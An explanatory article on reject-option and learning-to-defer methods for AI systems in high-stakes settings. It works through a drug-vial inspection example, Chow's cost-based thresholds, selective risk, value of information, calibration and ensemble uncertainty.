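# When AI systems should answer, defer, escalate or abstain in high-stakes scientific and industrial decisions

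## What does it mean for an AI system to defer, escalate or abstain?

Most machine-learning models return an answer for every input, including inputs on which they are likely to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this a drawback wherever a wrong prediction can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or engineering. Designers can instead have a system act on its output only when the output looks reliable, and otherwise pass the case to a person or another machine, or leave it unanswered. The idea began about seventy years ago with machines that read printed numbers on checks.

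For example, a drug factory might fill glass vials with an injectable medicine and use a camera to photograph each one. A model estimates from the photograph how likely the vial is to be defective, for instance because the glass is cracked. If the estimate is 3%, the model's verdict is "sound", with 97% confidence. The system can then release the vial for packing, scrap it, or send it to a human inspector.

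To *accept* an output is to act on it without further review. The camera system accepts its own output whether it releases a vial or scraps one. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft set of European rules for AI in drug manufacturing, uses "accept" and "reject" for verdicts on the product, so a scrapped vial is rejected in that sense even though the system accepted its own output. In machine learning, by contrast, to "reject" a case means to make no prediction about it.

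To *defer* is to hand the decision to another decision-maker, usually a person (here, the inspector) but possibly a second machine, such as a slower scanner that examines each vial from several sides. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe systems in which a model that uses little compute handles most cases and one that uses more handles the difficult ones.

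To *escalate* is to send a case to someone with more authority, expertise or resources than the first reviewer. Suppose the inspector finds the same hairline crack in three vials within an hour. The inspector can scrap those vials, but only the quality manager can stop the line and hold the whole batch, so the inspector escalates the case to the manager.

To *abstain* is to give no answer. Mathematically, the model outputs either a prediction or a symbol that stands for "none". But when a model inspecting vials in a factory abstains, the vial is still on the conveyor belt. If the belt keeps running, the vial reaches the packing hall with the good ones, and the factory has in effect released it. If a gate pushes aside every vial that lacks a pass, the factory has scrapped it. A third design drops it into a holding tray. The *default action* is whatever happens to a case that nobody has decided,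 and there is always one, even if the people who built the line never considered it.

The rule in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) has the system act on a prediction if confidence reaches a set level and otherwise fall back to a safe default. Deferral also needs a default that settles what happens to cases no one has reviewed, such as forty vials still in the tray when the inspector goes home.

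### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

The level of confidence at which the system switches from deciding to not deciding is its *threshold*. Two figures describe what a given threshold achieves. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides itself. *Selective risk* is the error rate among only those cases. In the usual notation, f is the model, and g(x) equals 1 if the system decides case x and 0 if it does not. Coverage is then the average of g, and selective risk is

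$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The formula amounts to wrong decisions divided by decisions made.

The figures below are invented, but they resemble those of a reasonably good system. The camera examines 1,000 vials, and the factory sends every vial below the threshold to the inspector.

| Threshold | Vials the system decides | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective risk | Vials sent to the inspector |
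|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 45 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 940 | 94% | 25 | 2.7% | 60 |
| 0.90 | 850 | 85% | 12 | 1.4% | 150 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 60% | 2 | 0.3% | 400 |

Coverage and selective risk both fall as the threshold rises, but at different rates. Sending the first 60 vials to the inspector removes 20 wrong decisions, or one for every three vials. The next 90 remove 13, or about one for every seven, and the last 250 remove only 10, or one for every 25. At the strictest setting, the inspector sees 400 vials, but the camera would have judged 357 of them correctly, so most of this checking is unnecessary in hindsight.

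The best row depends on what the factory cannot change. Ruggieri and Pugnana set out two standard versions of the problem. In one, the designer fixes the highest tolerable selective risk and maximizes coverage. A factory that tolerates a 2% selective risk would choose the 0.90 threshold from this table. In the other, the designer fixes the coverage and minimizes risk. If the inspector has time to check only 60 of every thousand vials, the factory has to use the 0.80 threshold and accept 25 errors.

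*Calibration* means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The camera made 10 errors on the 250 vials with confidence between 0.90 and 0.99, so it was right on 96% of them. If its average confidence on those vials was also 96%, it is well calibrated in that range. Calibration makes the threshold easy to interpret, because a vial that just clears 0.90 has a one in ten chance of being misjudged.

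A threshold can still be useful when calibration is poor, if confidence ranks the cases in roughly the right order. Doku shows that accuracy among the decided cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. This condition can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a technician replaces the lamp over the line, and glare from the new one makes the model classify 40 intact vials as cracked, each with confidence above 0.99. The system now gets 52 of 850 decisions wrong at the 0.90 threshold, or 6.1%, and 42 of its 600 most confident decisions wrong, or 7.0%. Raising the threshold to keep only those 600 would therefore increase the error rate.

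Doku found such reversals in real data on film ratings. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, a confidence score based on the number of past observations produced as many reversals as abstaining at random. The table therefore describes a system only under the conditions in which it was tested. Annex 22 seems to account for this. It calls for manufacturers to monitor a model's performance regularly, and gives a change in lighting as an example of what to watch for.

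### From check reading to deferral

C. K. Chow of Burroughs gave the problem its mathematical form in a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (IEEE Press, 1977). The paper dealt with machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise made some numerals ambiguous. Chow treated refusal as one more decision alongside the possible characters, so a machine reading ten digits had eleven choices. He assigned a greater loss to a misreading than to a refusal, usually much greater, because he considered undetected errors the most serious concern in designing such a machine. The losses could also differ between errors, since reading a four as an asterisk might do less damage than reading it as a nine.

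When all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to refuse whenever the probability of the most likely character is below a threshold. That threshold depends only on how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

In 1970 Chow, by then at IBM, returned to the trade-off between errors and refusals. Refused characters went to a second scan or to manual inspection, so the machine was already deferring in the present sense. Chow proved that under the best rule the earliest refusals always buy the largest reduction in errors, which is the pattern in the vial table. A second result was more surprising. The error rate follows from the refusal rates alone:

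$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s)$$

Here t is the largest chance of error at which the machine still answers (one minus the confidence threshold), and R(s) is the share of characters it refuses when that limit is s. As the limit rises, the machine answers for a few more characters, each with a chance of error equal to the limit at that point. Adding up those chances gives the total.

This was useful in practice because a machine can count its own refusals, but finding its errors takes a person who knows the right answers. In the vial example, the factory can calculate that 250 vials with an average confidence of 96% should contain 10 errors, without opening any of them. The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Chow suggested comparing the predicted trade-off curve with the observed one as a quick check on the design's assumptions.

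Hendrickx and colleagues trace the reject option to 1970, while *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to 1957. Character recognition remained a natural application for decades. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (1992), Garris and Wilson compared two ways for a neural-network reader at NIST, the US standards institute, to refuse to classify a character.

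Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases, where two answers fit the evidence about equally well. It offers little protection against cases unlike anything in the training data, where a model may assign high confidence to its answer without good reason. Hendrickx and colleagues call refusing to answer ambiguous cases ambiguity rejection and refusing to answer unfamiliar ones novelty rejection.

Coverage and selective risk are terms from *selective classification*, which Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analyzed systematically in 2010. Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user sets a target error rate and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, and the method looks for a rule that meets the target while deciding as many cases as possible. Until then, the theory had mostly not addressed what happens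 after a system declines to decide. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced *learning to defer*, which also takes into account how well the human expert would do on the case.

### Why scientific and industrial decisions are harder

When a bank's machine misreads a check, someone usually notices soon, and the bank can return the money. Mistakes in a laboratory or factory often can't be caught as quickly or undone.

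The first difficulty is that the correct answer may only become known later. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A drug company used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of deviations, meaning departures from approved manufacturing procedure. The company's quality team approved every grade, and every grade looked reasonable. Then a periodic review compared several months of results and found that one site's deviations had never been graded above medium. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model scored events low when reports lacked words such as "sterile", and some of those events should have counted as high risk.

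The tool's coverage, as defined above, was zero because a person reviewed every case, but the errors still went through. The company also could not have calculated an error rate at the time, because filling in the "wrong decisions" column of the vial table requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

Serious failures are also rare, which makes averages misleading. Say that 5 of the 1,000 vials have cracks. A machine that released every vial without inspecting it would have 100% coverage and a selective risk of 0.5%, lower than the camera's 1.4% at the 0.90 threshold, but it would release all the cracked vials. To be 95% sure that a system misses fewer than one in a thousand cracked vials, a tester would have to test it on about 3,000 cracked vials without a single miss. At five cracked vials per thousand, the line would have to fill about 600,000 vials to supply that many. Annex 22 would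 have manufacturers divide their test data into subgroups, for example by type and severity of defect, and make each subgroup large enough to support a conclusion.

The decisions also differ in whether they can be undone. The factory can recall a released vial only until a nurse injects it. Scrapping is final too, but it loses only one vial. Holding the vial keeps both options open, which is a good argument for making it the default. Selective risk in its usual form doesn't reflect these differences, because it counts scrapping a good vial and releasing a cracked one as one error each. Assigning a different loss to each type of error, as Chow does, handles the problem better if someone can estimate those losses.

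Holding vials for inspection also has drawbacks. On a line that fills 100 vials a minute, the 0.99 threshold sends 40 a minute to the inspector, far more than one person can examine with care. The tray fills up, the line stops, and patients may wait for the medicine. If the inspector hurries, they may make the same errors that the camera avoided.

Annex 22 allows an "undecided" verdict when a model's confidence is very low. It also says that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well the current process performs. A manufacturer that has never measured how many cracked vials its inspectors miss cannot tell whether sending them another 250 of every thousand vials improves safety.

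## When is a wrong answer worse than no answer?

Chow's threshold comes from comparing two costs. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs E, and abstaining costs A, all in the same units. If the system's best answer has probability q of being right, answering costs (1 − q)E on average, while abstaining costs A whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is cheaper when

$$(1-q)\,E < A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 1-\frac{A}{E}$$

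Under the optimum rejection rule in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a system should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold, which rises as wrong answers become worse relative to abstaining. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) treats a misrouted support ticket as five times as bad as having a person review it, so the system should route a ticket itself only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If misrouting were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be 99%. A language-model test that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for blanks creates the same trade-off.

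Abstaining can also do so much harm that a system should always answer. With two possible answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so a system should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as harmful as an error. The simulations in *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) show a turning point at exactly that ratio. For a system that identifies digits from 0 to 9, the threshold rises to nine-tenths, because its best guess is right at least one time in ten.

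Some designers cannot state A, for instance because it is hard to weigh injuries from errors against staff time spent on reviews. They can instead fix a tolerable selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both alternatives lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a cutoff and abstain when it is above. Fixing a target therefore still implies a judgment about how much worse an error is than a review. A factory that chooses a confidence threshold of 0.90 in effect treats a wrong decision as ten times as bad as a review, and raising the threshold to 0.99 makes that a hundred times.

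### What the rule assumes

Chow's rule is optimal if the designer knows both costs, the probabilities are calibrated, and each case stands alone.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and costs that are usually unknown. The lack of exact probabilities is less of a problem than it sounds. If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, a system only has to determine whether an answer is more than 80% likely to be right. Whether the true figure is 88% or 96% makes no difference, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Errors in the probabilities do harm only when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

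In the support-ticket experiments, the fixed 80% rule deferred every ticket in seven set-ups that prompted a language model for its answer, because the models' confidence signals were too weak. This prevented misrouting, but a company could have had the same result without a model. Thresholds chosen on separate labeled data worked better and lowered the modeled cost for all four classifiers trained on the task.

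Cases are not always independent of one another. Errors can occur together, as when glare from a new lamp makes the camera misjudge 40 vials, and a hundred cracked vials in one shipment may do more than a hundred times the damage of one. People may also change their behavior in response to the threshold. *When In Doubt, Abstain* models applicants who alter their data to get past a classifier, and finds that the best threshold is then higher, because a high threshold discourages unqualified applicants from trying. Finally, cases share the same reviewers, so sending one vial to the inspector leaves less time for the next.

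### Two thresholds for the vials

So far every error has cost the same. In the vial factory the two possible errors differ enormously. Let p be the probability that a vial is defective, and suppose that releasing a defective vial costs 1,000, scrapping a good one costs 2, and having the inspector review a vial costs 0.5. The average costs of the two automatic actions are then

$$\text{release: } 1000p \qquad\qquad \text{scrap: } 2(1-p)$$

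With no inspector, the factory should release a vial when 1000p is less than 2(1 − p), or when p is below 2/1002, about 0.002. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a system that checks scientific claims. If wrongly supporting a claim is four times as bad as wrongly refuting it, the system should mark the claim as supported only when the odds in the claim's favor are better than four to one.

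An inspector who never makes a mistake adds the option of review. Review costs 0.5 whatever p is, because the inspector releases every good vial and scraps every bad one. Releasing without review is cheaper when 1000p < 0.5, which means p is below 0.0005. Scrapping without review is cheaper when 2(1 − p) < 0.5, which means p is above 0.75. Between those two values, review is the cheapest option.

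The system must put the probability that a vial is sound at 99.95% or more before releasing it, but needs only a 75% probability that it is defective before scrapping it, so a single confidence threshold can't cover both decisions. The release limit also requires very accurate calibration, and confirming it with 95% certainty would take about 6,000 vials without a defect.

Real inspectors miss things. Suppose this one misses 5% of defective vials and releases them. Each review now carries an extra expected cost of 0.05 × 1000p, so it costs 0.5 + 50p in total. The two comparisons become

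$$1000p < 0.5+50p \;\Rightarrow\; p < \frac{0.5}{950}\approx 0.00053$$

$$2(1-p) < 0.5+50p \;\Rightarrow\; p > \frac{1.5}{52}\approx 0.029$$

The release threshold hardly moves, because very few vials near it are defective and the inspector has almost nothing to miss. The scrap threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.029. A vial with a 50% chance of being defective costs 1 on average to scrap but 25.5 to review, since the inspector misses one defect in twenty and each miss costs 1,000. Even a vial with a 3% chance of being defective, which the camera would label sound with 97% confidence, is slightly cheaper to scrap (1.94) than to review (2.00). A factory that kept the policy designed for a perfect inspector would therefore review vials with a defect probability between 0.029 and 0.75, even though missed defects make reviewing them more expensive than scrapping them.

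A 5% miss rate may be generous. Restore Health Consulting's *Understanding regulatory expectations for manual visible particle detection* cites a 1995 conference report that people detect about 70% of particles 150 microns wide in injectable products. That figure is old and concerns particles, which may be harder or easier to see than cracks. If the inspector did miss 30% of defects, review would make sense only between about 0.0007 and 0.005. Telling inspectors to be stricter has its own cost, because, as *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* explains, raising the chance of catching defects also raises the number of good units that inspectors reject. Write D for the cost of releasing a defective vial, S for that of scrapping a good one, c for the price of a review, m for the share of defects the inspector misses and f for the share of good vials the inspector scraps.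 The general limits are

$$\text{release if } p < \frac{c+fS}{(1-m)D+fS} \qquad \text{scrap if } p > \frac{(1-f)S-c}{(1-f)S+mD}$$

Doctors have used this scheme for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give modern versions whose formulas match those above, with scrapping in place of treatment and the inspector in place of the test.

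Data from real equipment support the same conclusion. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared policies on 15 public datasets. Their system listed the answers it could not rule out and deferred a case unless exactly one remained. When a missed positive cost 5 times as much as a false alarm, deferral reduced total cost only if a review cost no more than 0.82 false alarms. When a missed positive cost 50 times as much, that limit rose to 4.35. Under their standard settings, deferral reduced total cost only if reviewers made errors on fewer than 18% of cases. Their rule probably tolerates less reviewer error than the vial policy because it sends the same cases to review however good the reviewer is. With the vial costs, some review remains worthwhile until the inspector misses about 75% of defects, provided that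 the factory adjusts its thresholds to the inspector's miss rate.

On one of the datasets, which covers air-pressure systems in Scania trucks, the policy cut the expected cost of breakdowns by 65.3% compared with a cost-tuned threshold without review. It also sent 34.1% of cases to technicians. At that rate, the dataset's 76,000 records would lead to about 26,000 inspections for about 1,300 failures.

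### What a review really costs

The review cost of 0.5 in the vial example includes the inspector's time but not late deliveries or a stopped line. If the line produces 100 vials a minute, each worth 2, a one-minute stop costs 200. If that happens once in every 400 reviews, the average cost of a review doubles to 1.

In research, the easiest loss to overlook is a missed discovery. Suppose a model that screens chemical compounds abstains on one with a 2% chance of leading to a product worth $1 million, and the laboratory drops compounds by default when the model abstains. A $5,000 test would show whether the compound will lead to that product. Dropping it saves $5,000 but gives up $20,000 on average. The laboratory's accounts will never show that loss, although they would show the cost of a failed experiment immediately.

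Reviewers also have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each expert in each period, because a workload that balances over a month can still be impossible on a given day. A designer can account for such a cap by raising the nominal cost of a review until the number of cases worth reviewing fits the time available. The table does this for the inspector who misses 5% of defects. The thresholds follow from the formulas above, and the last column uses invented figures.

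| Price per review | Release below | Scrap above | Vials to review, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.029 | 150 |
| 1.0 | 0.0011 | 0.019 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 0.0016 | 0.0096 | 60 |
| 1.9 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |

If the inspector can check 60 vials in every thousand, the right price for a review is 1.5, which is 1.0 more than its actual cost. The factory doesn't pay the extra 1.0. That amount is the benefit it gives up by not reviewing one more vial, so it is also the most the factory should pay, on top of the ordinary 0.5, for one more review. Limited capacity narrows the range of defect probabilities that lead to a review at both ends. A vial with a defect probability of 0.001 now leaves the factory unchecked, and one with a probability of 0.02 is scrapped without review.

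The cost of deferring can change from one case to the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to human experts. The optimal policy defers when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below 1 − M/E. This is Chow's threshold with A replaced by M, the cost of the review plus the future cost of adding to the experts' backlog. When the backlog reaches its limit, M is infinite and the system accepts every answer. That may be tolerable in customer support, but a drug factory would do better to stop production until an expert is available.

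A fixed miss rate is another simplification, since tired reviewers make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with accumulated workload and sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases sent to people. If fatigue raised the vial inspector's miss rate from 5% to 30%, the scrap threshold at a price of 0.5 would fall from 0.029 to 0.005. The right policy could therefore change during a shift.

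### When to take another measurement

Sending a vial to the inspector is a way of buying information, and so is taking a second photograph. The *value of information* is the amount by which a measurement lowers the expected cost of the best available action, averaged over the results it might give. Write R for the expected cost of the best action on present evidence. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) proves that one more measurement beats acting now exactly when

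$$R_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{after the result}}\right] > \text{cost of measuring}$$

Suppose the factory buys a scanner that costs 0.1 per vial. It flags 90% of defective vials, but also 10% of sound ones. The inspector still charges 0.5 and misses 5% of defects.

| Probability of a defect | Best action without a scan | Expected cost without a scan | Expected cost after a scan | Value of the scan |
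|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Release | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | Review | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | Scrap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

For the vial with a 0.01 probability of a defect, a flag raises that probability to about 0.083, and the factory can scrap the vial without a review. A clear scan lowers the probability to about 0.0011. The vial still needs a review, but the inspector is much less likely to miss a defect because the vial is less likely to have one. The scan is worth 0.31, three times its price.

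The vial at 0.5 is the most uncertain of the three, but scanning it is worthless because even a clear scan would leave a 10% chance that it is defective, and the factory would still scrap it. For the vial at 0.0001, a flag would change the decision from release to review, but flags on such vials are nearly always false, so the scan is worth less than it costs. The inspector's own check is most valuable near 0.002, where releasing and scrapping cost the same. It is worth about 1.9 there, which is why the review range in the earlier table disappears when a check costs that much.

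These sums assume the scanner and the inspector make mistakes independently. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption about medical tests, and note that real results may be correlated. If both the scanner and the inspector tend to miss hairline cracks, a clear scan is less reassuring than the table suggests.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents that can question a user before acting. The agent estimates how each possible reply would change its best action, and asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. One test mixed a guessing game about animals, worth 1 point for a correct answer, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. This advantage is not surprising, because a confidence threshold does not depend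 on whether the agent is guessing an animal or a disease. Across the four tasks, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it relies on the model's estimates of what the user might say, which could be wrong in an unfamiliar field.

Planning only one measurement ahead can also miss useful combinations, because two measurements may be informative together when neither is worth taking alone. *NeuronSifter* (2026), a system for choosing interventions in the central nervous system, can plan several measurements together. It subtracts the cost of each measurement and a penalty for the chance that the measurement fails.

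A review can also provide evidence about the model's accuracy, a benefit that none of these sums include. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If it starts overconfident and accepts everything, it never receives the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy while evidence is scarce, so it defers more at first. This leads to more early reviews than the individual cases justify, but those reviews show where the threshold should be.

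### Is abstaining the cautious choice?

For the vials, a wrong answer is usually worse than no answer, but only because the holding tray keeps both options open. Abstaining is no safer than the default action that follows it.

Abstaining can be dangerous when it leaves a patient untreated, as it can with malaria. The disease can kill young children, and effective treatment is fairly cheap. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that where malaria is endemic and no test is available, fever alone is enough to justify treating a child. A diagnostic system that abstained until it was 90% sure would leave many sick children untreated, even though its selective risk (the error rate on cases it answers) might be very low.

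Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, measured a similar effect in simulated traffic. Cars warned each other by radio about hazards such as accidents or flooded roads, but some sent false reports. An approaching car had to decide whether to change its route. Under a forced rule, it always decided on the reports available. Under an abstaining rule, it waited when reports were thin or contradictory. In encounters where the car had any reports, the abstaining rule led to outright errors 4.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the forced rule. The result for drivers depended on what a car did if it was still unsure when it reached the hazard.

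| Policy | Missed hazards per 1,000 encounters | Unnecessary detours per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Forced rule, never unsure | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| If still unsure, keep the route | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| If still unsure, follow the likelier answer | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| If still unsure, treat the hazard as real | 84.5 | 123.2 |

The abstaining rule made fewer outright errors than the forced rule in every version of the simulation. But when unsure cars kept going, they missed 36.8 more hazards per thousand encounters than cars that had to decide at once. Waiting was still useful because more reports arrived as the car approached, and cars that waited and then guessed did better than the forced rule on both measures. In dense traffic, where reports were plentiful and cars were seldom unsure, the difference in missed hazards fell to 6 per thousand. The simulations used invented attackers, so the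 exact figures may not apply to real roads, but the same mechanism should apply to any system that continues by default when unsure.

Abstaining is not neutral when people disagree about the costs. If a vial has a defect probability of 0.004 and the inspector misses 5% of defects, the factory should release the vial if releasing a defective one costs 100, send it for review if that costs 1,000, and scrap it if that costs 10,000. Someone who holds the vial for review "to be safe" is acting on the middle estimate. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes the same difficulty in medicine. Researchers have no agreed way to set the probability at which treatment should begin, withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, and individual doctors and patients weigh the risks differently.

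Disagreements about how much weight to give each kind of error matter most in borderline cases. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) examines how factories approve a manufacturing process as able to stay within its specifications. Giving more weight to wrong approvals reduces them but increases wrong rejections, and both effects are largest for processes close to the required standard. A designer can therefore run the policy with the lowest and highest weights that anyone seriously defends. The disagreement matters only where the action changes, and someone with the authority to settle the weights should do so openly before the system encounters those cases.

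The people harmed by errors may also be different from those harmed by delay. Suppose each vial sent to review costs the factory 0.5 and also does 1.0 of harm to patients because their medicine arrives late. If the factory counts only its own costs, it will review every vial with a defect probability above 0.0005. If it counted the harm to patients too, it would release vials up to 0.0016. The bias can also run the other way. A factory that bears only 100 of the 1,000 in losses from a defective vial will release vials up to 0.0053, ten times the limit it would use if it bore the full loss. Individual employees face the same distortion, since a manager may dismiss an inspector for releasing a cracked vial but is unlikely to trace a shortage to one inspector's caution.

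Researchers can also pass on costs to others by abstaining. *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind* (2025) considers research reports that can decline to make a prediction for some kinds of case, after which readers collect new data. It measures the harm of abstaining by the error that remains in the readers' prediction once they have that data. This leaves out the price of the new study, which someone other than the researcher may have to pay.

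## How can a system tell that its answer is unreliable?

Every threshold in the vial factory depends on the probability that a vial is defective, so the policy is only as good as the model's estimate. To detect unreliable answers, designers can use the model's own stated probability, compare several models or several answers, test for unfamiliar inputs, or add a separate checker. Each of these signals misses some kinds of error. Statistical methods can convert a signal into a guaranteed error rate, as long as conditions do not change.

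### The model's own probability

A neural network that classifies images ends by computing a score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax converts these scores, z, into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the camera's model scores "sound" at 4.0 and "defective" at 0.5, the probability of "sound" is 97%. This signal requires no extra computation, because the model already produces it.

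The probability a neural network gives for its answer is often too high. Training pushes the probabilities toward 100% on the training examples, and the network then gives similar probabilities on new cases, where it is right less often. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant before they are converted to probabilities. The constant is chosen on separate labeled cases. When there are only two possible answers, a constant of 2 lowers a probability of 97% to 85%. In this two-answer case, the correction makes a probability threshold more accurate but leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it does not separate good answers from bad ones any better.

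Probabilities can also be calibrated and still useless. If 5 vials in every 1,000 are cracked, a model that gives every vial a 0.5% chance of being cracked is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions give no reason to inspect one vial before another. Calibration tests can miss this because each real case has only one outcome. If a company given a 12% risk of default does default, nobody can tell whether 12% was right.

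Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing cases whose outcomes follow known rules. They hid some of the facts and calculated the exact probability of the outcome given the rest. In one case, a memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, and the exact probability of default is 12.3%. Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities when predicting the results of peer review. Sonnet 5.5 came closest on company defaults and on whether an AI agent had leaked a secret. A designer would therefore have to check a model's probabilities on the task the system will perform.

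### Doubt that more data would remove

Even a model that had learned Dai and colleagues' rules perfectly would be unsure about that company, because the memo omits facts that affect the outcome. Wimmer calls this *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning that the available features don't determine the answer even if the model is correct. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises when there are too few observations to tell which model is correct.

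In the vial factory, a photograph may show a line that could be either a crack or a scratch. This doubt is aleatoric because a million more training photographs from the same angle would not settle it. The factory needs a different measurement, such as a photograph from another side. If the factory switches to amber glass, the model may be unsure because it was trained on few amber vials. In that case it needs more training data, and a few hundred labeled examples might be enough.

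Several models together can help to separate the two. Suppose that four models examine two vials. For one vial, all four put the probability of a defect at 50%. For the other, two models put it at 2% and two at 98%. The average is 50% in both cases, but only the second vial shows disagreement about what the evidence means. *Entropy*, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers, makes the split exact:

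$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{average doubt of each model}} + \text{disagreement}$$

Here M is the number of models and p̄ is their average probability. The total is 1 bit for each vial. Disagreement among the models accounts for none of it for the first vial and 0.86 bits for the second.

The formula works less well in practice. Models trained on the same data may agree because they share a bias, and their agreement then looks like aleatoric doubt or certainty. Bessa (2026), who proposes a new training method to address this, cites benchmarks in which no existing method reliably separated the two kinds of doubt. The split is useful for deciding where to look for improvements, but it is too uncertain for deciding what to do with an individual vial.

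### Disagreement among models

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. On the film ratings that Doku studied, abstaining on the quarter of cases where five models disagreed most reduced the typical error from 1.024 to 1.001 rating points. Abstaining instead on the quarter with the fewest past observations raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035. Five models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

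A system can also learn when to distrust an ensemble. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trained a small network to predict whether an ensemble had misclassified a medical image. The network uses the ensemble's highest average probability and the entropy of its average probabilities, and learns from held-out images with known diagnoses. Across twelve sets of scans, the learned policy had an area under the risk-coverage curve (selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage) that was on average 68.2% smaller than that of a plain confidence threshold. On one set of chest X-rays, both policies were right on about 99.7% of the images they accepted, but the threshold sent 40 images to a person and the learned policy sent 18.

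The paper attributes much of the gain to disagreement within the ensemble, but the entropy of an average does not measure disagreement. It is 1 bit for both vials above. With only two possible diagnoses, the highest probability determines this entropy, so the second number adds no information. Any gain on such tasks must come from something else, perhaps the small network learning that some levels of confidence are less reliable than they appear. Some tests were also very small. On one set of head scans, the area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 images, with two errors among the accepted images under each policy.

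Training several large networks may take too much computing power. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) starts instead from one trained network and varies its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Most small changes to the weights hardly affect how well the network fits its data, but a few combinations of weights affect it strongly. The method finds those combinations, changes them at random many times, and runs the network after each change. The spread of the outputs gives an interval around the prediction. The method keeps adding combinations until its 90% intervals contain at least 90% of the values in a held-out set.

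Coveney's group had seen a similar concentration in CovidSim, Imperial College London's simulation of the pandemic. Highfield (2026) recounts in *How Science Works* that the group counted 940 parameters, examined 60 and found that 19 dominated the predictions. The concentration can be even greater in neural networks. Three combinations of weights were enough for a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete. The standard Bayesian version of the method, which narrows the range of plausible weights as data accumulate, covered only about 60% of the held-out values even with 50 combinations.

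The successful version averages the misfit over the training examples, so its intervals do not narrow just because there are more examples. On a simple test curve, the results were essentially the same with 50 training points as with 1,000. The intervals are therefore error bars fitted to past errors and do not show how much doubt more data would remove. The 90% figure also does not come from an independent test, because the method used the same held-out values (about 100 for concrete) to decide when to stop adding combinations.

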